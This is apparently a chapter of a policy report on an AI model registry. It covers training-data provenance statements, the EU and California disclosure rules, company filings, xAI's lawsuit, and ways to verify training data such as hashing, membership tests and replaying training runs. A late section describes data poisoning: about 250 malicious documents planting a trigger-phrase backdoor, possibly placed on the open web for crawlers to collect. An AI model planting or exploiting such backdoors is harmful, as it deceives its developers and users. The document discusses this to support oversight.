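McKernon and colleagues propose a sensible way to limit paperwork. A developer groups similar models into a family and files a complete entry only when a new version exceeds the most capable existing version by 20% in size, compute, amount of data or a measured dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer reports only the name. All models in a family must have the same security and the same openness, so a company gains nothing by putting every model into one family. A model released more than two years after the family's registration starts a new family.

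The 20% rule has a loophole if each model is compared with the one before it. A developer could release five successive models, each trained with 15% more compute than the last, and file only a name for each. The fifth would have used twice the compute of the model in the last complete entry. The office could close the loophole by measuring every increase from the model in that entry.

Two years between renewals is too long for a field like test results. McKernon and colleagues think that even one year would leave entries outdated, but they object to the Commerce Department's quarterly plan because it would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more. Their twice-yearly check is reasonable if it mostly confirms that nothing has changed. Size and training compute need no review once a version is final. A change of owner, status or openness should prompt its own filing. The twice-yearly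 check can then focus on contacts, tests and security, which become outdated without any event that would prompt a filing.

### A short form or a long one

A short form takes less staff time to complete and gives intruders less to steal. Detailed or frequent demands may also lead some companies to avoid the register, and start-ups, which have far fewer lawyers, may one day have to file too. These are further reasons for McKernon and colleagues' rule that every field must serve a stated purpose.

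Supporters of a longer form can point out that officials will consult the register when something has gone wrong, which is a bad time to begin collecting facts. The usual reply is that the office can ask the company then, and for many fields that works. The number of layers in Model M will be the same next month, and its developer can supply it in an afternoon. But nobody can reliably reconstruct who copied the weights last March unless somebody logged it at the time. Web pages used in the training data get taken down, and the employees who chose them leave. If a company waits until an emergency to decide who may shut down its best-selling model, other executives may dispute the decision.

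The registry should therefore include a field if an official would act on the answer and could not get it in time by asking later. Contacts and version names easily meet this test, as do a provenance statement, a chain of custody and a named officer with halt authority, although those last three take more work than anything on New York's list. Layer counts, client lists and data centre addresses do not meet it, and the office can request them when a case requires them.

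New York City's experience suggests that a short form will grow. Its register of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, which McKernon and colleagues call the first significant one, began in 2019 by listing each tool's agency, name, date of first use, purpose and function. A later city plan added details of training data, the type of model and whether the tool stored identifying information. This supports starting small, since the city was able to add fields later, but it also supports critics who say that registers expand.

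In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's Department of Financial Services as willing to do a lot of rulemaking and enforcement. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expects it to vigorously enforce the plain duties to file and pay, but is unsure how it will handle vaguer standards. That is a good reason to build the form from names, numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers where possible. If the office must accept every complete and truthful filing, the office and the filer must both be able to tell when a filing is complete.

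### A skeleton entry for Model M

The entry below assumes that Model M's developer, Company A, is privately held, rents computing power from a cloud provider, and has finished training the model but has not released it. Later sections fill in the last three fields.

| Field | Entry | Update when |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A: legal name, trading names, registration number, addresses | Any of these changes |
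| Owners | Everyone with 5% or more, now or in the past five years | A holding crosses 5% |
| Contacts | Three people, one of them reachable at any hour | Anyone leaves; confirm twice a year |
| Model and version | Model M, version 1; trained, not released | Release, withdrawal or new version |
| Size | 400 billion parameters, all active | New version |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^25 in the first run and 4 × 10^25 in post-training, total 1.12 × 10^26; method attached; discarded runs listed separately | Further training |
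| Data, amount and type | 30 trillion tokens in the first run; text | Further training |
| Design | Language model, not sparse; text in, text out | New version |
| Hardware | Peak capacity 2.3 × 10^19 operations a second; name of cloud provider | Move to another cluster or provider |
| Use and monitoring | Two sentences on purpose; what the developer tracks and what triggers a response | Either changes |
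| Tests | Name, date, version tested and tester for each, with a reference to the report | New test; confirm twice a year |
| Security | Grade claimed, date, assessor | New assessment; confirm twice a year |
| Openness | Weights: no. Data: no. Source code: no | Before any publication |
| Provenance statement | | |
| Chain of custody for the weights | | |
| Accountable officer and halt authority | | |

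## Writing a training-data provenance statement

The first blank field in Model M's entry is the provenance statement. Company A has already reported that it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of text, but an official can't tell from that number where the text came from. The text consists of 21 trillion tokens from the web, 4.5 trillion of computer code, 2.4 trillion licensed from publishers, 0.6 trillion from users of Company A's products and 1.5 trillion of synthetic data (text generated by other AI models). A token count that omitted the synthetic data would still be within the 5% margin that McKernon and colleagues allow.

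The EU and California both make developers publish information about their training data. Their forms are a useful starting point, but neither requires a signature or a record of exactly which version of a dataset was used to train the model.

### Recording the sources

Company A should keep its record while it gathers the data. It can then fill in any government's form from the same record. The work has six steps:

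1. List every source, with one row for each dataset, contract, web crawl or product. The list includes post-training data, such as sample answers that Company A paid people to write, which are not part of the 30 trillion tokens. Each row gives the number of tokens left after filtering and how many times the training run read them.
2. Record how and when Company A obtained the source, and on what legal basis.
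3. Log what Company A filtered out, how much of it there was, and why.
4. Identify the synthetic data, the models that wrote it and any documents they worked from. If a model paraphrased a novel, the novel belongs in the record too.
5. Fix the version of each dataset, so that nobody can quietly replace it later.
6. Have a named person sign the result.

The legal basis for the licensed text is simple, because Company A has contracts with dates and terms. The basis for web text is usually open to dispute. American developers tend to rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In the EU, a copyright exception allows copying for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. The record should state which basis the company relied on at the time, without arguing that it was right.

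Suppose Company A began with 90 trillion tokens of web text. According to its log, it removed 48 trillion as duplicates, 19 trillion as low-quality text, 1.2 trillion because site owners had opted out, 0.3 trillion as illegal or dangerous, and 0.5 trillion because they overlapped with published tests. That leaves 21 trillion. An official can check the subtraction and see which kinds of removal Company A never attempted.

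Company A can identify the exact version of its dataset with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. At about four bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens take up roughly 120 terabytes, or 120,000 files of one gigabyte each. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for all the files take up less than four megabytes. Company A can then hash that list and submit the result, which is 64 characters long, without handing over any data. If a court later asks for the files, its experts can recompute the hashes to check whether Company A has produced the same ones. The hashes wouldn't show whether Company A had trained the model on those files.

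The signature should cover the list of sources, the log and the hash together. The signer could declare, "After reasonable inquiry, I know of no source of training data for Model M, version 1, that this statement omits, apart from the gaps it lists." The last clause matters because some gaps are unavoidable. For example, Company A may have no collection dates for a dataset it downloaded years ago. If the office must accept every complete and truthful filing, "not known", with a reason, has to count as a complete answer. Otherwise a developer that doesn't know a date could file only by making one up.

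### The European template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the EU's form. Every provider of a general-purpose model must fill it in, including those that give their weights away, and must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary covers all stages of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering. A provider that keeps training the model on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

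Much of the form consists of tick-boxes and short descriptions. The provider reports the amount of text by ticking less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Company A would tick the last box for Model M, but that band no longer separates large developers from small ones. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that Google ticked it for Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face ticked it for SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters.

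The rules on naming sources are stricter and vary with the kind of source. Suppose 14 trillion of Model M's web tokens came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and 7 trillion came from Company A's own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages. Suppose also that the code in its training data came from free public collections.

A provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that the provider used. Model M's public text, including code, comes to 18.5 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 555 billion tokens. A public collection as big as GPT-3's training set could therefore go unnamed. So could 2 billion tokens of virology papers, which may matter far more to an official concerned about biological weapons.

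Company A must describe the kinds of site it crawled itself, give the crawler's name, behaviour and dates, and list the top 10% of the sites' domain names by the amount of content it took. If it crawled 5 million domains, the list has 500,000 names. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that the Commission didn't say whether to measure content by file size, tokens or something else. The choice probably changes little for a text model, but a video site would rank much higher by file size than by the length of its transcripts.

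The domain rule has a bigger gap because it applies only to crawling by the provider or on its behalf, and the Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. Company A can therefore name Common Crawl, link to it and describe in general terms how it selected pages, without listing domains for two thirds of Model M's web text. A developer that relied entirely on ready-made crawls would not have to list any domains.

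For licensed data, the provider says only whether it has licensing agreements and what types of content they cover. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the agreements because they signed them. The provider must name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. If it trained on user data, it must describe the products the data came from. If it used synthetic data, it must name any models on the market that generated the data and describe any other models that did.

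The remaining questions cover opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. It recommends but doesn't require that providers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used the site.

### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers post the required documentation on their own websites, and do so again before each substantial modification. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law, which requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve items:

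- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, how many data points there are, and of what types
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed the data, when it collected them and when it first used them
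- whether it used synthetic data.

California requires some useful information that the EU leaves out, such as why a developer cleaned its data. It also defines training to include testing and validating a system, so a developer reading the law literally would describe its test data as well. But the law has no equivalent of the EU's 3% and 10% rules. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor any official guidance defines how much detail a high-level summary needs. The copyright item is not very useful, since almost any large collection of recent text will contain copyrighted work.

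Enforcement also differs. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check which individual works the provider used. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) identifies the state's general law against unfair competition as the likely route for enforcement.

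### What companies have filed

The training-data statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI contain little that distinguishes one company from another. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. Anthropic went through the statute's twelve items in order and disclosed that it collects public web pages with its own crawler, but Goodwin's review found that it also named no specific datasets. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, also follows the statute's order and describes its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

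European filings began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched model pages, company websites and technical reports for summaries. By January 2026 they had found five, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They marked each summary against 242 criteria, weighted by importance, to produce separate scores for transparency and usefulness.

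The Swiss AI Initiative did best with the summary for its Apertus models, which scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A data summary Microsoft published with Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the EU summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues included it because its structure was so similar. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

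These scores measure how well a provider filled in the template. The assessors did not compare the answers with the training data. The template is also easier for some developers than for others. Bria AI, which got a B+ and an A, trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

In a later count, shortly before fines became possible in August 2026, Maynard found summaries for eleven models from seven providers. Google, Meta and OpenAI were now among them, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were not. Maynard mostly attributes the absences to the transition rules, which give models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Those rules can't explain why Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026, had no summary.

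The summaries were hard to find. No official list exists, and Maynard had to extract the answers for SmolLM3 from the source code of a web application. A register could easily fix this by linking to the summary in each model's entry.

The prospect of fines may have helped prompt OpenAI to publish its training-data summaries. The first versions of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July, just before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model went on the EU market.

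The Astra summary is much better than OpenAI's California filing. It gives a size band for each type of data and a latest collection date of 6 August 2026, and lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. But the only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. Where the template calls for a list of domain names, OpenAI describes categories, such as patent repositories and legal resources, which does not appear to meet the 10% rule. The template's licensing question offers "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box, "other", with a note about broad partnerships.

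Some answers also need explaining. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling period, more than two years before the company existed, but says in its California filing that it began collecting data in about 2018. Both could be true if the earlier date refers to material gathered by somebody else. OpenAI also answers "no" to training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" to training on data from its other products, which include ChatGPT. The "no" may mean that no outside user had yet tried Astra itself. An official with both filings in one entry could notice these apparent inconsistencies and ask OpenAI about them.

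### Model M's statement at three levels

Company A could describe Model M's data in a short notice, a fuller public summary or a confidential ledger. A notice in the style of the California filings might read:

> Company A develops its models using publicly available text and code, licensed material, information from users, and synthetic data. Its datasets contain trillions of tokens. Some of this material may be protected by copyright or include personal information. The company filters its data to improve quality and safety. Collection began in 2019 and continues.

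The public summary follows the EU template and applies its naming rules in full. The ledger is the record from the six steps.

| Data | Public summary | Confidential ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, 21 trillion tokens | Common Crawl by name; own crawler's name, dates and behaviour; top 10% of the domains it crawled | 14 trillion from Common Crawl, by release; 7 trillion from own crawler, with tokens for every domain |
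| Code, 4.5 trillion | Name and link for each collection above 555 billion tokens; general description of the rest | Every collection, with tokens under each type of software licence |
| Licensed text, 2.4 trillion | That agreements exist and cover text | Each licensor, contract date, permitted uses and tokens |
| User data, 0.6 trillion | Products it came from | Dates, terms of use in force, opt-outs applied |
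| Synthetic text, 1.5 trillion | Models that wrote it, with links to their summaries | Tokens from each model and the documents it worked from |
| Post-training data | General description of the sample answers and tasks | Suppliers, types of task, amounts |
| Filtering | Treatment of opt-outs and illegal content | Full log of removals, with amounts and methods |
| Version | Number and date | Hashes and signature |

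People come to a provenance statement with different questions, and the three documents differ a good deal in how many they can answer.

| Question | Notice | Public summary | Confidential ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: did Company A copy a particular news site? | No answer | Yes, if it crawled the site itself and the site is in the top 10% | Yes for its own crawl; for Common Crawl, after a search of the files |
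| Copyright: did it have a licence from the site's owner? | No answer | Only that it has some licences | Yes, with the contract |
| Privacy: did it train on users' conversations? | Only "information from users" | Yes, with the product | Yes, with dates and opt-outs |
| Privacy: is one person's information in the data? | No answer | No answer | Not directly, but shows where to search |
| Dangerous material: did it remove papers useful for making biological weapons? | No answer | Only if the papers are illegal | Yes, with the filter and the amount removed |
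| Contamination: could the model have seen a test in advance? | No answer | Not if the test came out after the last collection date | Which tests Company A searched for and what it removed |

Even the ledger won't settle every copyright question. An illustrator or novelist wants to know whether a particular work was used, and a domain name only shows that Company A visited the site where the work appeared. Somebody would still have to search the files for it. OpenAI opposed requiring this in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), its representative told California legislators that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

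People asking about their own data have had similar difficulty. Researchers at two Californian universities sent formal requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed the request for training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. A ledger wouldn't force a company to answer, but the company would find it harder to claim that it doesn't know where to look.

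The public forms are weakest on dangerous material because their designers wrote them for other readers. The Commission wrote its template mainly for copyright holders, people whose data a developer has used, and researchers. Its question about removals covers illegal content, but much of the scientific literature that could help a weapon-maker is legal. A frontier register exists partly to deal with catastrophic risk, so it should require developers to name any source rich in such material, whatever its size. Developers should name these sources in the confidential ledger, since a public list could show weapon-makers which papers to read.

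Contamination means that test questions, often with their answers, are in the training data. A contaminated model can score well from memory, and officials who rely on the score will misjudge what the model can do. Developers usually look for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but this method misses translations and paraphrases. Synthetic data is a particular problem because the model that generated it may have been trained on the test and may reproduce the questions in new words. The ledger should therefore name the tests that Company A searched for and describe the method, so that readers can tell what a claim such as "we removed test data" covers.

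Officials could also use the names of the synthetic-data models to identify the large model from which a small one was distilled. They would need this information if New York restored its clause on distilled models.

### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

Developers object that a detailed account of training data reveals their most valuable knowledge. Goodwin compares the choice, mixture and cleaning of data to a secret recipe. Developers can spend a great deal finding out which sources improve a model, and a competitor who read the results could skip the experiments.

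xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has taken this objection to court. It sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is unconstitutionally vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. In January it told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported.

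Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The property claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract and didn't show which specific secrets the law would make xAI reveal, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

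xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The company argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general facts about a product and that xAI still hasn't pointed to a secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, likens the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers need not hand over the datasets themselves.

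*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reports that one judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and a Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in New York, which is in a different circuit.

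The trade-secret objection is stronger for some facts than for others. A competitor learns little from knowing that Company A used Common Crawl, since almost everyone does. It would learn much more from the token count for each domain, the filtering methods or the number of times the training run read each source. Those details are in the ledger, which Company A would show only to the registry office. A trade secret keeps its value as long as competitors don't know it, so confidential disclosure to the office would preserve that value. xAI might still object to compelled speech, but its property claim would be much weaker.

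The illustrator and the newspaper can't read the confidential ledger, so filing it can't replace the public summary. That summary should follow the EU's naming rules, including the list of domains. Confidential filing also creates a new risk, because one office would hold the data recipes of every leading developer.

Company A can reduce that risk by keeping the ledger and filing only its hash, with a duty to produce the ledger within a few days of a request. The office could then check that the ledger had not changed since filing, and a thief who broke into the register would get nothing useful. The office could not compare companies' ledgers at leisure, but it has no obvious decision to make from such a comparison. Company A should still file the ledger's page on dangerous material in advance, because officials may need that information within hours.

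With those choices, the blank field in Model M's entry becomes:

| Field | Entry | Update when |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance statement | Version 1, with signer's name and date; link to the public summary; hash of the ledger; confidential page on dangerous material | Training on new data, a change to the ledger, or discovery of an error |

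## Checking a provenance statement

When Company A signs Model M's provenance statement, it makes three claims that an official may want to check: it trained the model on the listed data, it used no other data, and it obtained the data lawfully. Each claim needs different evidence, because Company A could have a valid contract for text it never used, or list every source honestly and still lose a copyright case.

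Company A's claim that it used no other data is the hardest to check. An official can look for signs of a listed dataset in the model, but doesn't know what to look for if the dataset is unlisted. Hidden training can also be quick. Suppose Company A secretly added 2 billion tokens of virology papers to Model M's training. The usual estimate is that this takes 4.8 × 10^21 operations, which the cluster that spent 90 days on the first run could do in about nine minutes.

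The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers checking whether a developer's declared work accounts for all the time its chips were running. But the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software. Estimates of this kind have wide margins of error, and nine minutes would fall within them.

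### Reading documents and contracts

Contracts and licences are the main evidence that a company obtained its data lawfully, although they can't show which data was used in training. For Model M's 2.4 trillion tokens of licensed text, an official can check that each contract permits AI training and was in force at the time, and can ask the publisher to confirm it.

Free public datasets are harder to check because their documentation gets lost as they pass through many hands. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. The team, which included lawyers, gathered every licence notice for these datasets on code- and data-sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data and not just to the accompanying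 code. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

The sharing sites stated no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. The team searched further and cut that share to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in the wrong category of permitted use, often one less restrictive than the dataset's authors intended.

The audit dates from 2023 and covered fine-tuning data, so its percentages may not hold for the code collections that Company A used, but it shows that an official shouldn't rely on the licence label on a download page. Even when the label is accurate, the licence covers only what the licensor owned, and Longpre and colleagues observe that most dataset makers seem to assume that they alone own their datasets. An official can establish what Company A copied and when, but a court has to decide whether copying a web page was fair use.

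### Committing to the data before training

If Company A files a hash of its dataset after training, the hash shows only that the dataset hasn't changed since the filing. By then, the company could have assembled a more respectable dataset than the one it used. Filing the hash before training makes this harder, because the company would have to prepare the false dataset in advance.

The hash can also let officials inspect single files. Company A hashes each of its 120,000 files, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It can then prove that a file belongs to the set by revealing the file and 17 hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed this kind of hash tree for training data, with the checker choosing which parts to inspect after the final hash is fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds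 a list of sources, cleaning programs and rules for admitting data, all tied to the same commitment.

A cleverer version makes the commitment shape the training itself. A training run usually starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order, and a program generates both from a number called a seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed calculating the seed from the data:

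seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

Here H is the hash function, d1 to dn are the pieces of training data, and r is a number the developer picks to allow more than one experiment. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the whole order in which the data is read. If a developer later swapped in a false dataset, the saved records of the training run would not match the order that dataset should have produced.

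This works only for data that exists before the model trains on it. A developer can commit to new datasets in stages, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during training. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply there. The protocol would therefore miss part of Model M's post-training, which accounts for 36% of the model's operations.

### Testing for a particular text

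A membership test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest kind measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and treats a very low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But a model also predicts stock phrases well, even when the text that contains them was not in its training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they find while wrongly flagging very few others. By that standard the results are poor. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried six published methods on the Pythia models, whose training data and its order are public. Using copies of the models saved partway through training, it compared texts already used in training with texts not yet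 used. Since the order was random, the two groups should have differed in no other way.

The tests detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of the texts the models were trained on, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of other texts. The 2.5% rate was for the smallest model. At that rate, an official who tested 1,000 articles the model was trained on and 1,000 it wasn't would flag about 25 of the first group and 10 of the second.

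Some earlier studies reported much better results because their comparisons were unfair. One well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the texts a model had been trained on and articles from after 2023 as those it hadn't. Wang and colleagues cite a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the first group, while wrongly flagging 5% of the second, by recognising older articles without using the model.

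Other researchers have done somewhat better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best methods averaged 0.68, and overall scores stopped improving beyond 13 billion parameters. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method and still scored below 0.7 in practical settings. Their method requires training many comparison models, and no registry office could afford to train many copies of Model M.

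The answer is more reliable in a few cases. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that the rate of false accusations can't be established for most of these tests, but makes an exception for canaries. A canary is a random string that a publisher hides on its site before anyone collects the page. Suppose the publisher picks it from 1,000 equally likely strings. If Model M had not trained on the string, the chance that it would predict the real one better than the other 999 would be 1 in 1,000. The paper also accepts evidence from watermarked text and from getting the model to reproduce the text itself.

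Testing a whole archive also helps, because many weak signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter get access to a model's probabilities and run such a test for an author who suspects copying. A registry office could take that role, either to support Company A's claim to have used a listed dataset or to investigate a text that somebody already suspects was used. It couldn't confirm that Company A used nothing else, because nobody can test every text.

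### Replaying part of the training run

Repeating part of the training run gives the strongest evidence. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checker who has one checkpoint and the training data used next can repeat that part of the run and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint.

Earlier researchers had used this method to test who owned a model, and Choi and colleagues adapted it to training data. In their protocol the developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the checker takes four steps:

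1. Recalculate the seed from the data, and confirm the starting weights and reading order.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and look for unusual jumps.
3. Test whether each checkpoint predicts the data just before it unusually well, since a model briefly remembers what it has just read.
4. Retrain the suspicious stretches and some random ones, and compare the results.

In the third step, the checker takes the model's average loss on data it never read and subtracts its loss on the piece being checked. The difference should peak at the first checkpoint after the model read that piece. Sampling 1% of the data was enough in most of the experiments. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, without any retraining, take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. For Model M's first run, that would be about 28 hours on the same cluster.

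The researchers tested the protocol on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. When they presented two joined training runs as one, the checks exposed the join. When they secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the memory test missed it because the checker didn't know to test for code. But the weights had moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed that the records didn't match the actual training. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or deliberately planted flaws.

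Small additions to the training data can go undetected because replay is normally inexact. Computers round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so two runs of the same stretch of training on the same data give slightly different results. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a few extra documents may fall within that tolerance.

Researchers have since tried to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact replay across three types of graphics chip, for an image model and for fine-tuning GPT-2. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, a company that builds such tools, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of its roughly 81,000 training steps on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit.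 With exact replay, even one undisclosed document should show up in the step that used it.

Gensyn's own measurements showed that training this way was about five times slower than normal, so Model M's 90-day run would take about 15 months on the same cluster. To rule out every hidden document, a checker would also have to replay every step, which means repeating the whole run. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. They can do so because Gensyn has published all the data, which Company A would not do.

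If a checker replays only some stretches of a run, the chance of catching a faked run depends on how much of it the developer faked. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives this chance as at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of stretches faked and k is the number replayed. If Company A faked half of them, five replays would catch it 97% of the time. If it faked 1%, five replays would catch it only 5% of the time, and the checker would need 299 replays for a 95% chance.

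The formula assumes that replay always exposes a bad stretch and that the developer can't predict which stretches the checker will pick. In SciCheck, the developer therefore commits to its checkpoints first, and the checker then draws the sample using random numbers generated after that commitment. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same order. Nguyen and colleagues tested their system only on networks with up to 500,000 parameters, and Model M has 800,000 times as many. The full system also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the checker trains a reference model for comparison.

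Replay also exposes the developer's secrets to the checker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the records matched. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, but they list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial replay as an open problem.

Cryptographic proofs could keep the secrets hidden, but in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove a finished model's loss on texts that an auditor picks, without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds. This method doesn't check the training history, but an official could use the loss in a canary test.

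### How few documents can corrupt a model

A provenance check also has to account for sources too small to appear in most summaries. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a hidden flaw in a model. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The flaw made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

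Gibberish is a fairly harmless flaw, and Model M has 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted flaw. But if 250 documents were enough to corrupt Model M, they would total about 420,000 tokens. The EU template lets Company A leave a public text dataset unnamed unless it exceeds 555 billion tokens, over a million times as much. A summary that reports only large sources therefore can't rule out a small one that corrupts the model.

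A longer list of sources wouldn't be enough either. An attacker could put malicious pages on the open web, where Common Crawl might collect them. Company A could then truthfully list Common Crawl as a source, and a perfect replay would confirm that the model was trained on exactly what the company listed. A fixed copy of the dataset is more useful because, when researchers discover malicious pages, Company A can search its files for them and officials can use the hash to confirm that it searched the right files. The public summary should also give the number and total size of unnamed sources, so that nobody mistakes the list for a complete one.

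### What the office could check for Model M

Company A has finished training Model M, so it is too late to calculate the seed from the data or for publishers to plant canaries. The registry office could still check the paperwork and a sample of the data. It would first confirm that the sources add up to 30 trillion tokens, that the subtractions in the filtering log are correct, and that the contracts cover the dates of collection.

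The office would then draw 150 documents at random from the hashed files and ask where each one came from. Baker and colleagues call this data tracing. Company A could point to the document's place in a public dataset, have the supplier confirm that it provided the text, or produce the program that generated it, if the document is synthetic. If 2% of the documents had a false or missing origin, a sample of 150 would include at least one 95% of the time. For computer code, the office would also trace the licence back to the author, as Longpre and colleagues did.

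A document that Company A can't trace and a positive membership test are both reasons to ask questions. Given its error rates, a membership test alone should never be enough to strike out an entry as false.

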